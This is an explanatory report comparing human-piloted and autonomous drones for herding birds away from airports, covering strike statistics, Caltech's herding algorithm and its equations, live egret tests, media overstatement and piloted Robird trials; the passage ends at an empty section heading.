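# Human or autonomous control of drones near airports: how to compare the reliability of pilots and algorithms

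## Why airports fly drones at birds, and what is being compared

A bird strike is a collision between a bird and an aircraft. Most do no damage, but a few stop engines. Airports therefore employ people to keep birds away from runways, and some have added small drones to the older tools of noise, guns and trained falcons. A pilot on the ground, an algorithm, or both together can steer these drones. The choice depends largely on reliability, a word that people in this debate use for at least three different things.

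### What bird strikes do

The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), collects reports of wildlife strikes from pilots, mechanics and airport staff. Its *Frequently Asked Questions and Answers* lists about 344,000 reported strikes between 1990 and 2025, about 24,500 of them in 2025, at 870 airports. Birds account for 96 percent. Worldwide, wildlife strikes killed more than 655 people and destroyed over 350 civil and military aircraft over the same years. The projected cost to US civil aviation has averaged about $272 million a year. The FAA's *Wildlife Strikes to Civil Aircraft in the United States, 1990–2024* (2025) projects $473 million in costs and 74,268 hours of aircraft downtime for 2024, but notes that this may be at the high end because the reported costs are so skewed.

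The rising count of reported strikes overstates the rise in danger. About 18 percent of reported strikes caused damage in 1995 and only 4 percent in 2024, probably in large part because people now report harmless strikes that they once ignored. Still, *Open versioned aggregates of the FAA National Wildlife Strike Database (1990-2026)* (2026) lists 901 damaging strikes for 2025, the most in any year of the series. The FAA also finds that, at airports certificated for passenger service, the rate of damaging strikes below 1,500 feet has held steady since 2000, while the rate on approach and climb above 1,500 feet has risen significantly. The agency credits wildlife management at airports for the steady rate below 1,500 feet.

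The damage from a bird strike depends on both the size of the bird and the height of the strike. Ducks and geese make up 4 percent of US strikes but 23 percent of those that cause damage. About 70 percent of bird strikes happen within 500 feet of the ground, where airport staff can act to prevent them. Kolomiiets (2026), in *Composition or encounter*, compared strikes within single species and found that those above 500 feet are several times more likely to damage the aircraft. Because reporting is voluntary, the data cannot show whether this difference comes from the energy of the collision or from the way people report strikes. Either way, a drone working close to a runway can address most strikes but will miss a fair share of the serious ones.

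### Flight 1549 and Muan

On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549, an Airbus A320 with 155 people on board, hit a flock of birds about two minutes after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York. It lost almost all thrust in both engines and landed on the Hudson River. Everyone got out, five of them with serious injuries. In *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds*, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, named the ingestion of large birds into each engine as the probable cause.

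The accident prompted Soon-Jo Chung, an aerospace engineer at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), to start work on herding birds with drones. He said in Caltech Magazine's *Birds of a Feather* that the passengers "were only saved because the pilots were so skilled", and that the next case might end differently. The NTSB credited the flight crew's decisions too, but also the cabin crew's work, the nearby rescuers, and the luck that the aircraft carried equipment for long flights over water. The accident is an awkward case for airport drones, because a drone guarding the runway at LaGuardia would probably never have come near the birds. They were Canada geese, and the aircraft met them 2,818 feet above the ground, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

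In the second accident, on 29 December 2024, a Jeju Air Boeing 737-800 landed on its belly at Muan International Airport in South Korea, overran the runway, hit a concrete embankment and exploded. The crash killed 179 of the 181 people on board. South Korean investigators have established that Baikal teal, a migratory duck, went into both engines. Their preliminary report, covered in DW's *South Korea* (2025), described feathers and bloodstains in each.

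How much the birds contributed to the outcome is less clear. Investigators told reporters that the pilots shut down the less damaged engine after the strike, according to Insurance Journal's *A Year On, Jeju Air Crash Report Delayed* (2025). Reuters' *Jeju Air jet still had a working engine when it crashed* reports, from the investigators' update, that the other engine was damaged but still working and that the aircraft could have kept flying on it. In simulations commissioned by the South Korean government, the passengers would have survived if the antenna base inside the embankment had been absent or built to break. The birds began the emergency, but investigators have yet to determine how much the engine shutdown, the undeployed landing gear and the embankment each contributed to the outcome. By late August 2026, police had sent seven transport ministry officials to prosecutors over a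 false press release but nobody over the cause of the crash, according to 안 (2026) in *600일 기다렸는데… 무안참사 첫 송치는 허위 보도자료 작성 국토부 공무원*.

The government acted before the birds' role had been established. In February 2025 the transport ministry announced bird-detection radar and at least one thermal camera for every airport in the country, along with mobile sound devices to deter medium and large birds, The Standard reported. Radar and cameras help airports detect a flock earlier but don't drive it away.

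### Why drones joined the older methods

Airports start with habitat management, which means making the airport and its surroundings unattractive to birds, for instance by removing food and standing water. If birds come anyway, staff set off pyrotechnics, broadcast recorded distress calls, fly trained falcons and sometimes shoot the birds.

Most of these methods need people on the spot and work only at short range. Both limits affect Incheon, South Korea's main international airport. It recorded 41 bird strikes in 2024, 19 more than the year before and the most in 11 years, according to documents cited in BizHankook's *The gateway to South Korea is at risk*. Its control team uses sound devices and firearms, and reportedly captures birds with firearms only within about 100 metres of the airport. The rules require at least 48 full-time staff. The airport had 46, 25 of them with at least five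 years' experience, and an airport official complained that many contract workers leave after a few months.

A drone extends the reach of such a team because it can fly out to a flock over water or rough ground and approach it from a chosen side, which a fixed loudspeaker cannot do. A falcon can fly out too, but falconry is hard to scale up. The FAA has put over $30 million into wildlife research since Flight 1549, including trials of drones for detecting, monitoring and "hazing" birds (harassing them until they leave).

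The World Economic Forum's *These autonomous drones could herd birds away from airports* (2018) describes manually piloted drones as expensive and limited by the number of qualified pilots. Both are reasons to automate even if every pilot flies very well, and they should be kept separate from the complaint that pilots are unreliable. An airport short of pilots might reasonably accept an algorithm that performs slightly worse than a good pilot, because on many mornings the alternative is no drone at all.

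### Herding and dispersal

Moving birds can mean two tasks that require different flying. Dispersal means frightening birds into leaving, whether or not the flock stays together. Herding means steering a flock away without breaking it up.

Herding relies on birds' habit of following their neighbours. When a drone moves close to the edge of a flock, the birds there change course, their neighbours respond, and the turn spreads inward until the whole flock has a new heading. Sheepdogs herd sheep in a similar way, but birds can also escape upwards or downwards. The drone has to steer the flock and keep it compact. According to *A Comprehensive Review of Shepherding as a Bio-inspired Swarm-Robotics Guidance Approach* (2019), the Caltech herding algorithm does both by guiding the flock's centre of mass and controlling how far the flock spreads.

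Two distances set the terms. Birds begin to turn away from a drone once it comes within their reaction distance, written R_fear. Inside a shorter distance, the sharp-evasion distance or R_agg, they climb, dive or turn abruptly, and the flock may break up. A drone that is herding therefore has to keep its own distance d from the birds between the two:

R_agg < d < R_fear

The birds do not react to a drone farther away than R_fear. If it comes closer than R_agg, the flock may scatter and leave the pilot or algorithm with thirty separate birds to deal with. The band between these distances moves with the birds, so staying in it requires matching their speed and anticipating their turns.

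Dispersal requires less precise control of the drone's distance from the birds than herding does. A drone that charges a group of gulls on the grass and scatters them in all directions may have done what the airport wanted, provided no aircraft is about to land. If an aircraft is on final approach, the same charge could drive birds into the protected zone, the volume of air around a runway or flight path that has to stay clear. A pilot who is good at dispersal is not necessarily good at herding, so results from one task are weak evidence of performance on the other.

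*Some Problems of Deployment and Navigation of Civilian Aerial Drones* (2021) mentions efforts to herd farm animals with piloted drones that bark. This is some evidence that human pilots can herd animals with drones, but it is weak evidence about geese, because livestock are slower than birds and cannot fly.

### Who steers

Between a person with a joystick and a machine on its own lie several arrangements. Suppose geese are drifting towards a runway.

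Under teleoperation, a pilot continuously steers the drone from a distance and decides how close to fly to the birds. Control is still partly automated, since an ordinary quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) keeps its own balance.

With motion primitives, the person chooses a ready-made manoeuvre, such as circling the flock, and the drone carries it out. The person still decides what to do about the geese but no longer makes each small correction.

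Under supervised autonomy, the system plans and flies the whole engagement (one attempt to move one flock, from first approach to the end of contact) while a person watches and can step in. Under full autonomy, nobody watches in real time, and the system decides when to approach and when to break off. People still draw the protected zone, set the limits and choose the software beforehand.

For herding, the most useful way to compare the arrangements is by who maintains the drone's distance from the birds. The pilot does this under teleoperation, while the machine can do it under the other three. With motion primitives and supervised autonomy, a person still keeps some control during the engagement.

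### The claim that opened the question

In August 2018 Caltech announced a herding algorithm that Chung had developed with colleagues there, at Imperial College London and at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology. According to the announcement, Chung considered some of the existing methods for controlling birds at airports expensive and manually piloted drones unreliable. A drone has to fly close enough to move the flock, but not so close that it risks scattering the birds and making them uncontrollable. "That's difficult to do with a piloted drone," he said in the Caltech Magazine account.

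Caltech's text warns about any pursuer that becomes too zealous and rushes at the birds. Engadget, a technology news site, changed the claim slightly, reporting that manually controlled drones can be unreliable because an operator who "gets too aggressive" could scatter the flock. An algorithm with a badly chosen distance setting would scatter a flock just as a rash pilot would. In this report, aggression therefore means flying closer to a flock, or closing on it faster, than the task allows, whether a pilot or an algorithm is in control. Minimum distance and closing speed measure it.

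Chung's argument is plausible, and he has worked on the problem for years, but he is also explaining why his own method is needed. The Caltech account gives no count of hand-flown engagements that failed. In the field test it describes, a single drone kept a flock of dozens of birds out of a designated airspace in Korea, but there is no human pilot's result for comparison. Chung's co-author Aditya Paranjape hoped the study would give airports an incentive to develop autonomous drones, according to Imperial College London's *‘Sheepdog robot’ herds birds away from flight paths*. Even if Chung is right, the distance problem is an objection only to teleoperation. A pilot who selects a circling manoeuvre and leaves the spacing to the machine avoids most of it, so the argument supports shared control but not the further step to full autonomy.

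### Three meanings of "reliable"

When a manufacturer, a regulator and a wildlife officer call a drone reliable, they may have three separate facts in mind.

When a manufacturer calls a drone reliable, it usually means that the motors, battery and radio link keep working. The natural measure is failures per flight hour. Many of these failures have nothing to do with whether a pilot or an algorithm is steering, although a lost link is more serious for a drone that depends on a distant pilot for every movement.

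A regulator's main concern is whether the drone stays within its permitted airspace, because a drone that strays into the path of an airliner is itself a collision hazard, possibly a worse one than the birds. The measure for this is how many times the drone leaves that airspace.

The wildlife officer wants the birds to leave, so reliability is measured per engagement. An engagement fails if the flock stays in the protected zone, comes straight back or, where the task was herding, breaks up. Chung's claim about hand-flown drones concerns these failures, not crashes.

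The three measures can give very different figures for the same flights. Suppose a drone flies 200 engagements in a season. A motor fails on one, the drone crosses its boundary on four, and the birds do not leave on 30. The company that runs the flights could truthfully advertise a reliability of 99.5, 98 or 85 percent. Improving one measure can also worsen another. A strict boundary that stops the drone short of the flight path improves the second figure, but it will sometimes let a flock escape that the drone would have turned away by continuing the chase.

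An airport's ultimate goal is fewer damaging strikes, but these are too rare for a single airport to use them to compare pilots with an algorithm. The 901 damaging strikes in 2025 average about one for each of the 870 US airports that reported strikes that year. An airport that switched from pilots to an algorithm, or back, might need many years of damage records to tell whether the change had helped, whereas a busy season might give it hundreds of engagements to compare.

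## The case for autonomous control

Advocates of autonomous herding treat it as a problem of holding position. To turn a moving flock, a drone has to stay close enough for the birds to react but not so close that they evade sharply, and it has to stay on the side that pushes them in the right direction. A computer that receives the birds' positions can recalculate the right spot many times a second and correct the drone's course each time. A pilot on the ground has to judge the same distances by eye or through a camera.

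In test flights in South Korea, egrets flying at about 9 metres a second turned away from a drone more than 20 metres off but dived when it came within roughly 10. At that speed, a flock heading straight for a hovering drone would cross the 10 metres between those distances in about a second, leaving a pilot little time to notice and back the drone away.

In Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone-Based Bird-Herding Is Taking Off*, Chung also said that pilots of radio-controlled aircraft might find it difficult "to learn and adapt to evolving flocking behaviors". Fortune (2018) went further than Chung's quoted remarks, reporting that human-flown drones often steer too close to the birds.

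The argument works only if someone can calculate where the drone should be and a machine can keep it there beside real birds. Chung and his colleagues have done a good deal of work on the calculation, but there is much less evidence that a machine can put it into practice with a live flock.

### A model of a frightened flock

Gade, Paranjape and Chung described the group's earlier algorithm, n-wavefront, in *Herding a flock of birds approaching an airport* (2015). A single drone influences n birds on the edge of the flock. According to *A Comprehensive Review of Shepherding as a Bio-inspired Swarm-Robotics Guidance Approach*, a weighting sets the balance between keeping the flock compact and moving it towards the goal. In simulation, this method diverted the flock better than pushing at its centre. They then analysed the method's stability in *Robotic Herding Using Wavefront Algorithm* (2015)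 and concluded that a drone could take a modelled flock around a perimeter without breaking it up. They had not yet tested the method on real birds.

The successor, m-waypoint, is the algorithm that Caltech announced in 2018. Paranjape, Chung and colleagues (2018), in *Robotic Herding of a Flock of Birds Using an Unmanned Aerial Vehicle*, built it on rules that Craig Reynolds wrote in 1987 for animating birds on a computer. Reynolds's birds avoid collisions, match their neighbours' velocity and stay near them. The herding model adds a preferred heading and a response to the drone. The acceleration of bird i is

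dv_i/dt = k_s Σ (1 − R_safe³/|r_ij|³) r_ij + k_a Σ (v_j − v_i) + k_g (v_d − v_i) + k_p H_i

The sums run over the neighbours j to which bird i responds, r_ij is the vector from bird i to bird j, and v is velocity. Each k is a gain, a number that sets the strength of one tendency.

The k_s term works like a spring, pulling two birds together when they are farther apart than R_safe, their normal spacing, and pushing them apart when they are closer. The k_a term makes a bird match its neighbours' velocity. The k_g term brings the bird's velocity back towards v_d, the velocity the flock had before anything disturbed it.

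The k_p term represents the bird's fear of the drone. H_i points away from the drone and has size 1/d², where d is the distance between the drone and the bird, so halving the distance makes the push four times as strong. The term applies only inside R_fear and while the distance is shrinking.

Paranjape and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on which birds respond to which, a slightly disturbed flock of this kind returns to formation exponentially fast. The drone can therefore approach from any side, provided it keeps a minimum distance. The equations don't model the abrupt climbs and dives that real birds make when a drone is within R_agg, so the researchers don't allow the drone to come that close.

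### Where the drone may go

R_agg sets one lower limit on the drone's distance from the birds. A second limit, derived from the forces inside the flock, is needed because a bird that flees without any sharp manoeuvre can still disrupt its neighbours. Its formula depends on how tightly the birds are flying.

In a dense flock the danger is crowding. A bird on the edge flees inwards, towards a neighbour that repels it. Suppose the birds tolerate a spacing no smaller than c × R_safe, where c is less than 1. Setting the drone's push equal to the neighbour's repulsion at that spacing gives the minimum approach distance:

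d_min = √[ c² k_p / ((1 − c³) k_s R_safe) ]

In a sparse flock the danger is separation. Suppose two birds have no other neighbours in common and the drone heads for the gap between them. Each bird flees partly sideways, away from the other, and beyond a communication range R_com they no longer respond to each other. Setting the sideways part of the drone's push equal to the birds' mutual attraction at that range gives

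d_min = [ k_p / (2 k_s (1 − R_safe³/R_com³)) ]^(1/3)

Both distances increase with k_p and decrease with k_s, so a drone must stay farther from a more fearful flock but can come closer to birds that hold together strongly. The drone may be at any point whose distance from the nearest bird is between R_min and R_fear. R_min is the larger of R_agg and the value given by whichever formula fits the flock.

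Even if the number is not exactly right, an airport can inspect a written limit like this before a flight, apply it the same way on every flight, and change it after a bad one. It cannot do that with a pilot's sense of distance, although it can train pilots and give them a rule of thumb.

### Choosing waypoints, flying and engaging

The flock is assumed to want to stay on a fixed heading, as migrating birds might. The drone therefore only has to shift the birds sideways until that heading carries them past the protected zone.

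The model treats the zone as a cylinder of radius R_PZ. The algorithm aims for a point beside the zone's centre, on whichever side is nearer to the flock when herding begins. That point lies at a distance R_div from the centre, equal to R_PZ plus a margin larger than the flock's own radius. The drone then repeats a short cycle:

1. The algorithm samples random positions from the permitted set.
2. It scores each position by how strongly a drone there would turn the flock towards the target. It discards positions that would turn the birds the wrong way and positions too close to one it has already kept.
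3. It keeps the m positions with the highest scores. In the simulations m was 5.
4. In the "fly" phase, the drone takes the fastest path to the next of these waypoints while avoiding collisions.
5. In the "engage" phase, it holds its place relative to the centre of the flock for a set time, τ_e. It breaks off early if neighbouring birds near it are about to lose contact with each other.
6. After the last waypoint, or when a time limit expires, the algorithm samples a new set.

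The cycle ends once the flock's original heading would take it clear of the zone.

The algorithm moves the drone between waypoints instead of keeping it at the single best position. Steady pressure in one place dents the flock, which weakens the push, and birds under prolonged stress may make sharp manoeuvres and split the flock. Moving between waypoints gives up some turning force to reduce that risk. Random sampling also lets the algorithm cope with flocks of irregular shape.

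Automatic control ought to help most in the engage phase. The drone has to keep a fixed offset from the centre of a moving flock, which no single bird marks. A pilot would have to estimate that centre while watching the nearest bird. Calculating it is simple once the birds' positions are known, so the algorithm's advantage depends heavily on how well it can detect the flock.

### What the egrets did

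The live flights took place in Daejeon, near the campus of the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST). Egrets nesting there flew home from a nearby hunting area at sunset. The team flew a quadrotor near them from various directions while another drone hovered high above and filmed both.

In one of the two approaches that Paranjape and colleagues examine closely, the drone came from the egrets' left with about 30 metres of clearance. The drone moved just a few metres, but the birds turned right, with little change in height. The researchers describe the new course as a 45-degree angle, but the velocities they list imply a turn of about 30 degrees, because the flock was already drifting to the right.

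In the other approach, the drone started closer and flew faster. The egrets hardly turned. They banked steeply, beat their wings hard, dropped, and continued towards their destination at a lower height. At an airport this would count as a failed engagement even though the flock stayed together, because the birds would still be heading for the protected zone.

From these flights, R_fear was estimated at more than 20 metres and R_agg at around 10 metres or less. The results fit Chung's claim that positioning decides the outcome. But there were only two approaches, and the drone's speed and starting distance both changed between them, so the flights cannot show whether speed or distance made the egrets dive.

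The paper also uses the gentler approach to estimate the gains in its model, treating the flock as five birds about 15 metres from the drone. The flock took about a second to complete half its change in sideways speed, from which the paper derives a k_g of 1.5. By the paper's own equations, the half-way time is ln 2 divided by k_g, so k_g should be about 0.7. Correcting this would also cut the estimate of k_p by about half, and k_p appears in both formulas for the minimum approach distance. It would not change the ratio of the two gains, which determines how far the flock turns.

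The paper's practical advice, based on the flights, is that the drone should wait between the zone and the approaching flock. If the birds keep coming, it should fly out to the edge of their reaction distance, then follow them as they turn, without closing in. A trained pilot could try to follow the same instructions, but whether a pilot could do so as accurately as a machine is an open question that the egret flights did not address.

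### How far out herding has to start

A drone can steer a flock correctly and still fail if it starts too late. Paranjape and colleagues derive the minimum starting distance by adding up how far the flock travels forward while the drone moves it sideways.

Suppose the flock flies at speed v_d on its original course. While the drone pushes, the flock moves at an angle θ to that course, at speed v. The push acts sideways and leaves the forward speed unchanged, so v cos θ = v_d. Each push lasts τ_e and shifts the flock sideways by v τ_e sin θ. The number of pushes needed to cover the sideways distance R_div is therefore

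n = R_div / (v τ_e sin θ)

Between pushes the drone spends a time τ_f flying to its next waypoint. In the worst case the birds return to their original heading at once and make no sideways progress during that time. Over a full cycle the flock advances by v cos θ × (τ_e + τ_f). Multiplying by the number of pushes gives the starting distance, measured horizontally from the centre of the protected zone:

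D = R_div cot θ (1 + τ_f/τ_e)

For example, suppose that R_div is 1 kilometre, the flock turns about 30 degrees, as the egrets did, and the drone spends as long flying between waypoints as pushing. The cotangent of 30 degrees is 1.73 and the bracket equals 2, so herding must start about 3.5 kilometres out. At the egrets' speed, the flock would cover that distance in a little over six minutes.

By the same formula, a drone that repositioned faster could start at a shorter distance. If it needed only a third as long to reposition as to push, it could start at 2.3 kilometres, but if it needed twice as long, it would have to start at 5.2 kilometres. The distances also strengthen the case for automation because nobody standing beside a runway can judge a ten-metre gap by eye from 3.5 kilometres away. A pilot would have to work from a camera image or a radar display, and would lose much of the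 advantage of human eyesight.

Some of the assumptions are generous to the drone. The derivation assumes the flock turns as soon as a push begins, but the egrets took about a second to turn half-way. It also leaves out the drone's limits, including its top speed, which matters because the loons in another round of live flights flew considerably faster than the drone.

### What the simulations add

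Paranjape and colleagues then ran the algorithm on simulated flocks. They measured how far the birds flew forward while the drone shifted them 30 metres sideways, a little less than the wingspan of an Airbus A320.

| Simulated flock | Closest approach allowed | Forward distance for a 30 m shift | Forward metres per sideways metre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 birds | 8 m | about 700 m | 23 |
| 16 birds | 5 m | about 270 m | 9 |
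| 5 birds | 5 m | about 150 m | 5 |

The drone diverted the flock in every case, and the birds stayed together. The group of five started almost in a line and gradually formed a rough pentagon as the drone herded it.

The difference between the 8-metre and 5-metre runs is the best figure for supporters of automation. Allowing the drone three metres closer cut the distance by a factor of about 2.6, close to the 2.56 predicted by the inverse-square law, (8/5)². So if a pilot needs three extra metres to allow for mistakes and a machine does not, the pilot may have to start more than twice as far out. That would be a large practical advantage for automation, and it would come from precision alone, even if pilots are careful.

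The case for autonomous control depends on the machine having a smaller spacing error than the pilot. If the tracking system misplaces the nearest bird by three metres, the machine needs the extra margin too. The paper did not measure the spacing error of either a pilot or its algorithm beside real birds.

The 5-metre limit used in the more impressive runs is also a problem, because it lets the drone come closer than either formula allows. For the simulated flock, the minimum approach distance is 5.34 metres under the dense formula and 6.4 metres under the sparse one. The simulated flocks held together anyway, which suggests that the formulas' minimums are larger than necessary, at least for birds that behave like the model. Real birds may behave differently, since the simulated birds had no rule that would make them dive as the egrets did. The simulation also set R_agg at 5 metres, while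 the egret flights suggest a value of around 10 metres or less. If the true value is near 10 metres, both the 5-metre and the 8-metre limit would let the drone come within the range at which the egrets dived.

Flock size is a further limit. The paper argues that one drone can frighten all the birds in a small flock at once, so the starting distance doesn't depend on their number, but that in a large flock it affects only a fixed number of birds at the edge. Those birds then have to turn all the others, so the distance grows in proportion to flock size. The estimate from the 16-bird run is about 17 metres per bird for a 30-metre shift, with the changeover between small and large flocks at about nine birds. At that rate, 100 birds would need 1.7 kilometres. This is a rough guide at best, because it rests on a single simulated flock.

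A 30-metre shift is also small beside a protected zone a kilometre or more across. The starting distance is proportional to R_div, so the simulated results can be scaled up. To move a flock sideways by 1 kilometre, the drone would have to start about 5 kilometres out for the five birds and 9 kilometres out for the sixteen. With the 8-metre limit, the sixteen birds would need about 23 kilometres. These distances all exceed the 3.5 kilometres in the worked example because the simulated flocks moved less sideways per metre flown than in the example.

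These distances would be just as difficult for a human pilot, so they don't favour hand flying. On these figures, a single herding drone could plausibly nudge a small flock away from a narrow approach path, but probably not steer a large flock around a whole airport. Chung told Caltech Magazine that the number and size of the incoming birds limit the algorithm's effectiveness, and the team planned to extend it to several drones.

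The paper notes that in the 16-bird run with the 8-metre limit, the drone might itself enter the protected zone while steering the birds out of it. It calls this a "minor point" and suggests starting farther away, but the risk of hitting an airliner makes the problem more serious at an airport.

### What the news reports said

The universities' announcements made stronger claims about the live flights than the paper did. Caltech credited the algorithm itself with keeping dozens of birds out of an airspace. Imperial College London called the trial the first of its kind "without human input". KAIST's release, which K-ERC reposted as *Robotic Herding of a Flock of Birds Using Drones* (2018), described an autonomous drone "successfully shepherding an entire flock of birds" out of an airspace near the campus.

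News outlets repeated this claim. Engadget (2018) wrote that the team had successfully tested its algorithm, and Digital Trends' *Caltech is training drones to ‘herd’ flocks of birds. Here’s why* also called the test a success. LAist's *A Caltech Scientist Is Training Drones To Herd Birds Away From Airplanes* said, "It's not just theoretical," but noted that no airport had yet adopted the technology.

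Paranjape and colleagues give the live flights a more modest purpose, to validate the flocking model and estimate its parameters. They demonstrate the complete algorithm only in simulation. They never say that the algorithm was steering the drone near the egrets, and they write that "we attempted to fly the herding drone in various directions", which is compatible with a person at the controls. If a person was flying, a human pilot deserves the credit for the approach that turned the egrets so neatly.

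Their account of that approach doesn't describe sustained herding either. The birds turned once, in response to a drone that had moved a few metres. They write that herding the flock away would be possible if the drone could fly along with it. They call for further experiments on live birds to find out what determines k_p and to provide "a conclusive validation of the herding algorithm".

The journalists are only partly to blame for the confusion. The paper's abstract mentions an "experimental demonstration of several facets of the herding algorithm" on live flocks, which a hurried reader could easily take for a test of the whole algorithm. Chung also told Inside Unmanned Systems that his team was the first to show that a drone could herd live birds effectively. The flights support only a weaker claim, that a drone in the right place can deflect a flock. The team may have made successful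 autonomous flights that it left out of the paper, but KAIST's release describes only the same egret and loon flights.

The stronger reading then entered the research literature. *Some Problems of Deployment and Navigation of Civilian Aerial Drones*, a 2021 survey, states that tests on a flock approaching a protected zone proved the algorithm's effectiveness. *A Comprehensive Review of Shepherding* describes the birds' behavior more carefully but also concludes that the experiments and simulations together showed the algorithm to be effective. An airport manager who read either survey could reasonably believe that the algorithm had already herded birds by controlling a drone.

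Two researchers were more cautious at the time. David Hyunchul Shim, a KAIST engineer and co-author, said in the K-ERC text that the team had "just completed the first step", with systems for bird detection, ranging and automatic deployment still to come. Magnus Egerstedt, a roboticist then at the Georgia Institute of Technology who was not involved, told Inside Unmanned Systems that the work was a promising first step. He thought future work would have to draw more explicitly on how real flocks behave.

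### What the algorithm takes for granted

The algorithm needs to know where the birds are, and Paranjape and colleagues assume that the drone receives real-time data on the flock, for example from a bird-detection radar. For their own live flights, they recovered the positions from overhead video, partly by hand. An airport would need the positions within a fraction of a second and accurate to a metre or two, because the permitted set depends on the distance to the nearest bird. If the radar showed the flock as a single blob, the algorithm could steer the drone in roughly the right direction but could not keep it 8 metres from the closest egret. To keep that distance, the drone would probably need its own cameras or range sensors.

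Airports are only now acquiring bird detection radar. According to Asia Business Daily's *"Preventing Bird Strikes"... Incheon Airport Introduces 'Bird Detection Radar'*, Incheon planned to have its system running in 2026 and to keep tuning it until 2027, and the initial round included seven South Korean airports.

An algorithm can still succeed when tracking is poor. *A Comprehensive Review of Shepherding* describes simulations in which the artificial shepherd had only a local camera view, not a complete picture of the flock. One established method mostly failed, but another, which always chased the animal farthest from the goal, succeeded every time. An algorithm can evidently be designed for a partial view, but m-waypoint was not, so its results with full information are weak evidence of how it would perform with less.

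It also needs values of R_fear and R_agg for the flock in front of it, and these can change with experience. The same review reports a trial in which a wheeled robot approached 30 sheep in a paddock. At first the sheep moved away when the robot was 60 metres off, but after two further trials they let it come within 10 metres. If birds at an airport grew used to a drone in the same way, settings that worked one month could be useless the next. A pilot might notice that the birds had stopped reacting and try something else, but an algorithm would do so only if someone had programmed it to.

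The fixed heading suits a flock passing through on migration, but not gulls that feed on the grass and circle back when disturbed. The starting-distance formula also has no clear meaning for birds already inside the zone. Much of an airport's daily work involves birds like these and calls for dispersal instead.

The largest omission for choosing between a pilot and a machine is still the lack of a human pilot's result. The study didn't compare its algorithm with a skilled pilot or a novice, even in simulation, where doing so would have been fairly easy. *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (Yadav, Jörg and Jain, 2026) has since compared joystick steering with ready-made manoeuvres on a simulated flock, but a person chose the manoeuvres, so it doesn't supply the comparison with full autonomy.

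### Since 2018

Paranjape and colleagues do not appear to have published a later test on live birds, and no one else appears to have tested m-waypoint on them. Other groups have flown autonomous drones at live birds using different methods.

The nearest precedent for machine herding is the Robot Sheepdog Project, which began in the late 1990s. *A Comprehensive Review of Shepherding* describes how a robot with a camera gathered a flock of real ducks on the ground and steered them to a goal. An algorithm developed from a model of the flock controlled the robot, and Chung's group hopes to achieve the same in the air. However, the ducks could not dive under the robot, and they were much slower than egrets.

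South Korea's transport ministry committed 5 billion won for 2025 and 2026 to develop a swarm of drones for airports, according to Unmanned Airspace. Asia Business Daily's *Tackling Wildfires and Repelling Birds* describes a planned system that would use radar, cameras and AI to detect birds within 4 kilometres of an airport, track them and disperse them automatically.

A 4-kilometre detection radius would leave little time for herding. In the worked example, herding has to start 3.5 kilometres out. Egrets would fly from the detection boundary to that point in about a minute, so a drone would already have to be waiting nearby. Even if the Korean system succeeded at dispersal, which is less demanding, that would not show whether a machine can stay within the narrow band of distances that herding requires.

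## The case for a human pilot

Human pilots have flown drones at birds at several working airports, while the evidence for Caltech's herding algorithm comes almost entirely from simulation. The people who run the piloted flights also think a good pilot, besides keeping the right distance, watches how the birds react, keeps track of aircraft and wind, and breaks off when something looks wrong.

Human pilots no longer fly all the drones used at airports. Flox Intelligence, which sells an autonomous drone system that detects wildlife and drives it off with sound, says it has deployed the system at the Swedish airports of Kiruna, Malmö and Umeå. The company reports success but gives no figures.

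### Thinking like a falcon

Much of the record of piloted flights comes from Robird, a 750-gram drone that looks like a peregrine falcon and flies by flapping its wings. The Dutch company Clear Flight Solutions developed it, and the Canadian drone company Aerium Analytics flew it at Edmonton International Airport in 2017. According to McCormick's *Robo Birds at Edmonton International* (2018), Jordan Cicoria, a managing director at Aerium, said that a pilot needs great control of the drone but also has to "think like a falcon". The pilot must anticipate how the birds will respond and steer them away from danger. Aerium therefore trains its pilots and observers in bird behavior. Its pilots also had to deal with real birds of prey that may have seen Robird as a threat.

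Steve Maybee, the airport's vice president of operations, gave an example of what a crew needs to know. Ducks and geese typically stay on the water when they see a falcon hunting, so Robird alone may keep them on a pond. If someone first scares them into the air with pyrotechnics, Robird can drive them away.

Gary Searing, executive director of Birdstrike Committee Canada, said in AIN's *Drones Find Niche in Wildlife Management* (2019) that the effectiveness of falcon-like drones depends on the species and "the skill of the operator". Both advocates and opponents of piloted control can cite this. If results depend on skill, they will be worse whenever a weaker pilot is on duty, which is a kind of unreliability.

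### The crews at Edmonton and Southampton

A Robird crew has two members. Aviation Week's *Bird-Scaring 'Robird' Drone Tested At Canadian Airport*, which Grams Luftfartsblogg (2017) reposted, describes how the two divided the work at Edmonton. The observer launched the drone by hand, then watched it, the birds and any approaching aircraft while staying in contact with the pilot. The pilot steered Robird at any flock too close to the airport. Robird had no camera, so the pilot had to judge its distance from the birds by eye from the ground.

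Aerium spent at least two months on a risk assessment before the first flight. Its crews followed a strict schedule approved by the airport and NAV CANADA, which runs Canada's air traffic control. They flew below 150 feet, stayed at least 50 metres from the runway edge, kept out of the approach paths and kept the drone in sight at all times. The pilots flew by hand, but a geofence, a boundary programmed into the drone, helped keep it away from aircraft by automatically turning it back at the edge of its permitted area.

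These precautions also limited what the trial could show about pilots. The crews could chase birds off the grass and ponds but could not herd a flock from inside an approach path, where the drone's position would matter most.

Aviation Week reported 150 Robird flights and an estimated 5,600 birds driven off, or about 37 per flight. McCormick reports more than 6,500 birds. Both totals came from Cicoria, and neither article explains how the crews counted or whether a bird chased on two days counted twice. Flights typically lasted five or six minutes, so the 150 flights totaled only 12 to 15 hours over three months. The airport reported no safety concerns but said it did not yet have enough data to compare Robird's costs and benefits with those of its older methods.

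A two-month trial of Robird began at Southampton Airport in England in October 2017. Dan Townsend, who managed airside operations and safety there, described it in *Robird cleared for take-off* (2018), published by NATS, the British air traffic control company. The airport planned the trial with NATS using a "bow tie" analysis, which maps each hazard's causes and consequences and the safeguards against them. Robird had its own callsign and its own strip in the control tower, the record controllers use to track an aircraft. The crew had to call the tower for permission to enter the runway, as the driver of an airport vehicle would.

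Radio contact is a practical advantage of having a crew. A controller who needs the drone out of the way can tell a person to land it, using procedures the tower already has for vehicles. An autonomous system would need another way to receive the instruction and confirm that it had complied. This supports having a responsible person within reach of a radio, even if that person isn't flying the drone.

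### The Brussels test

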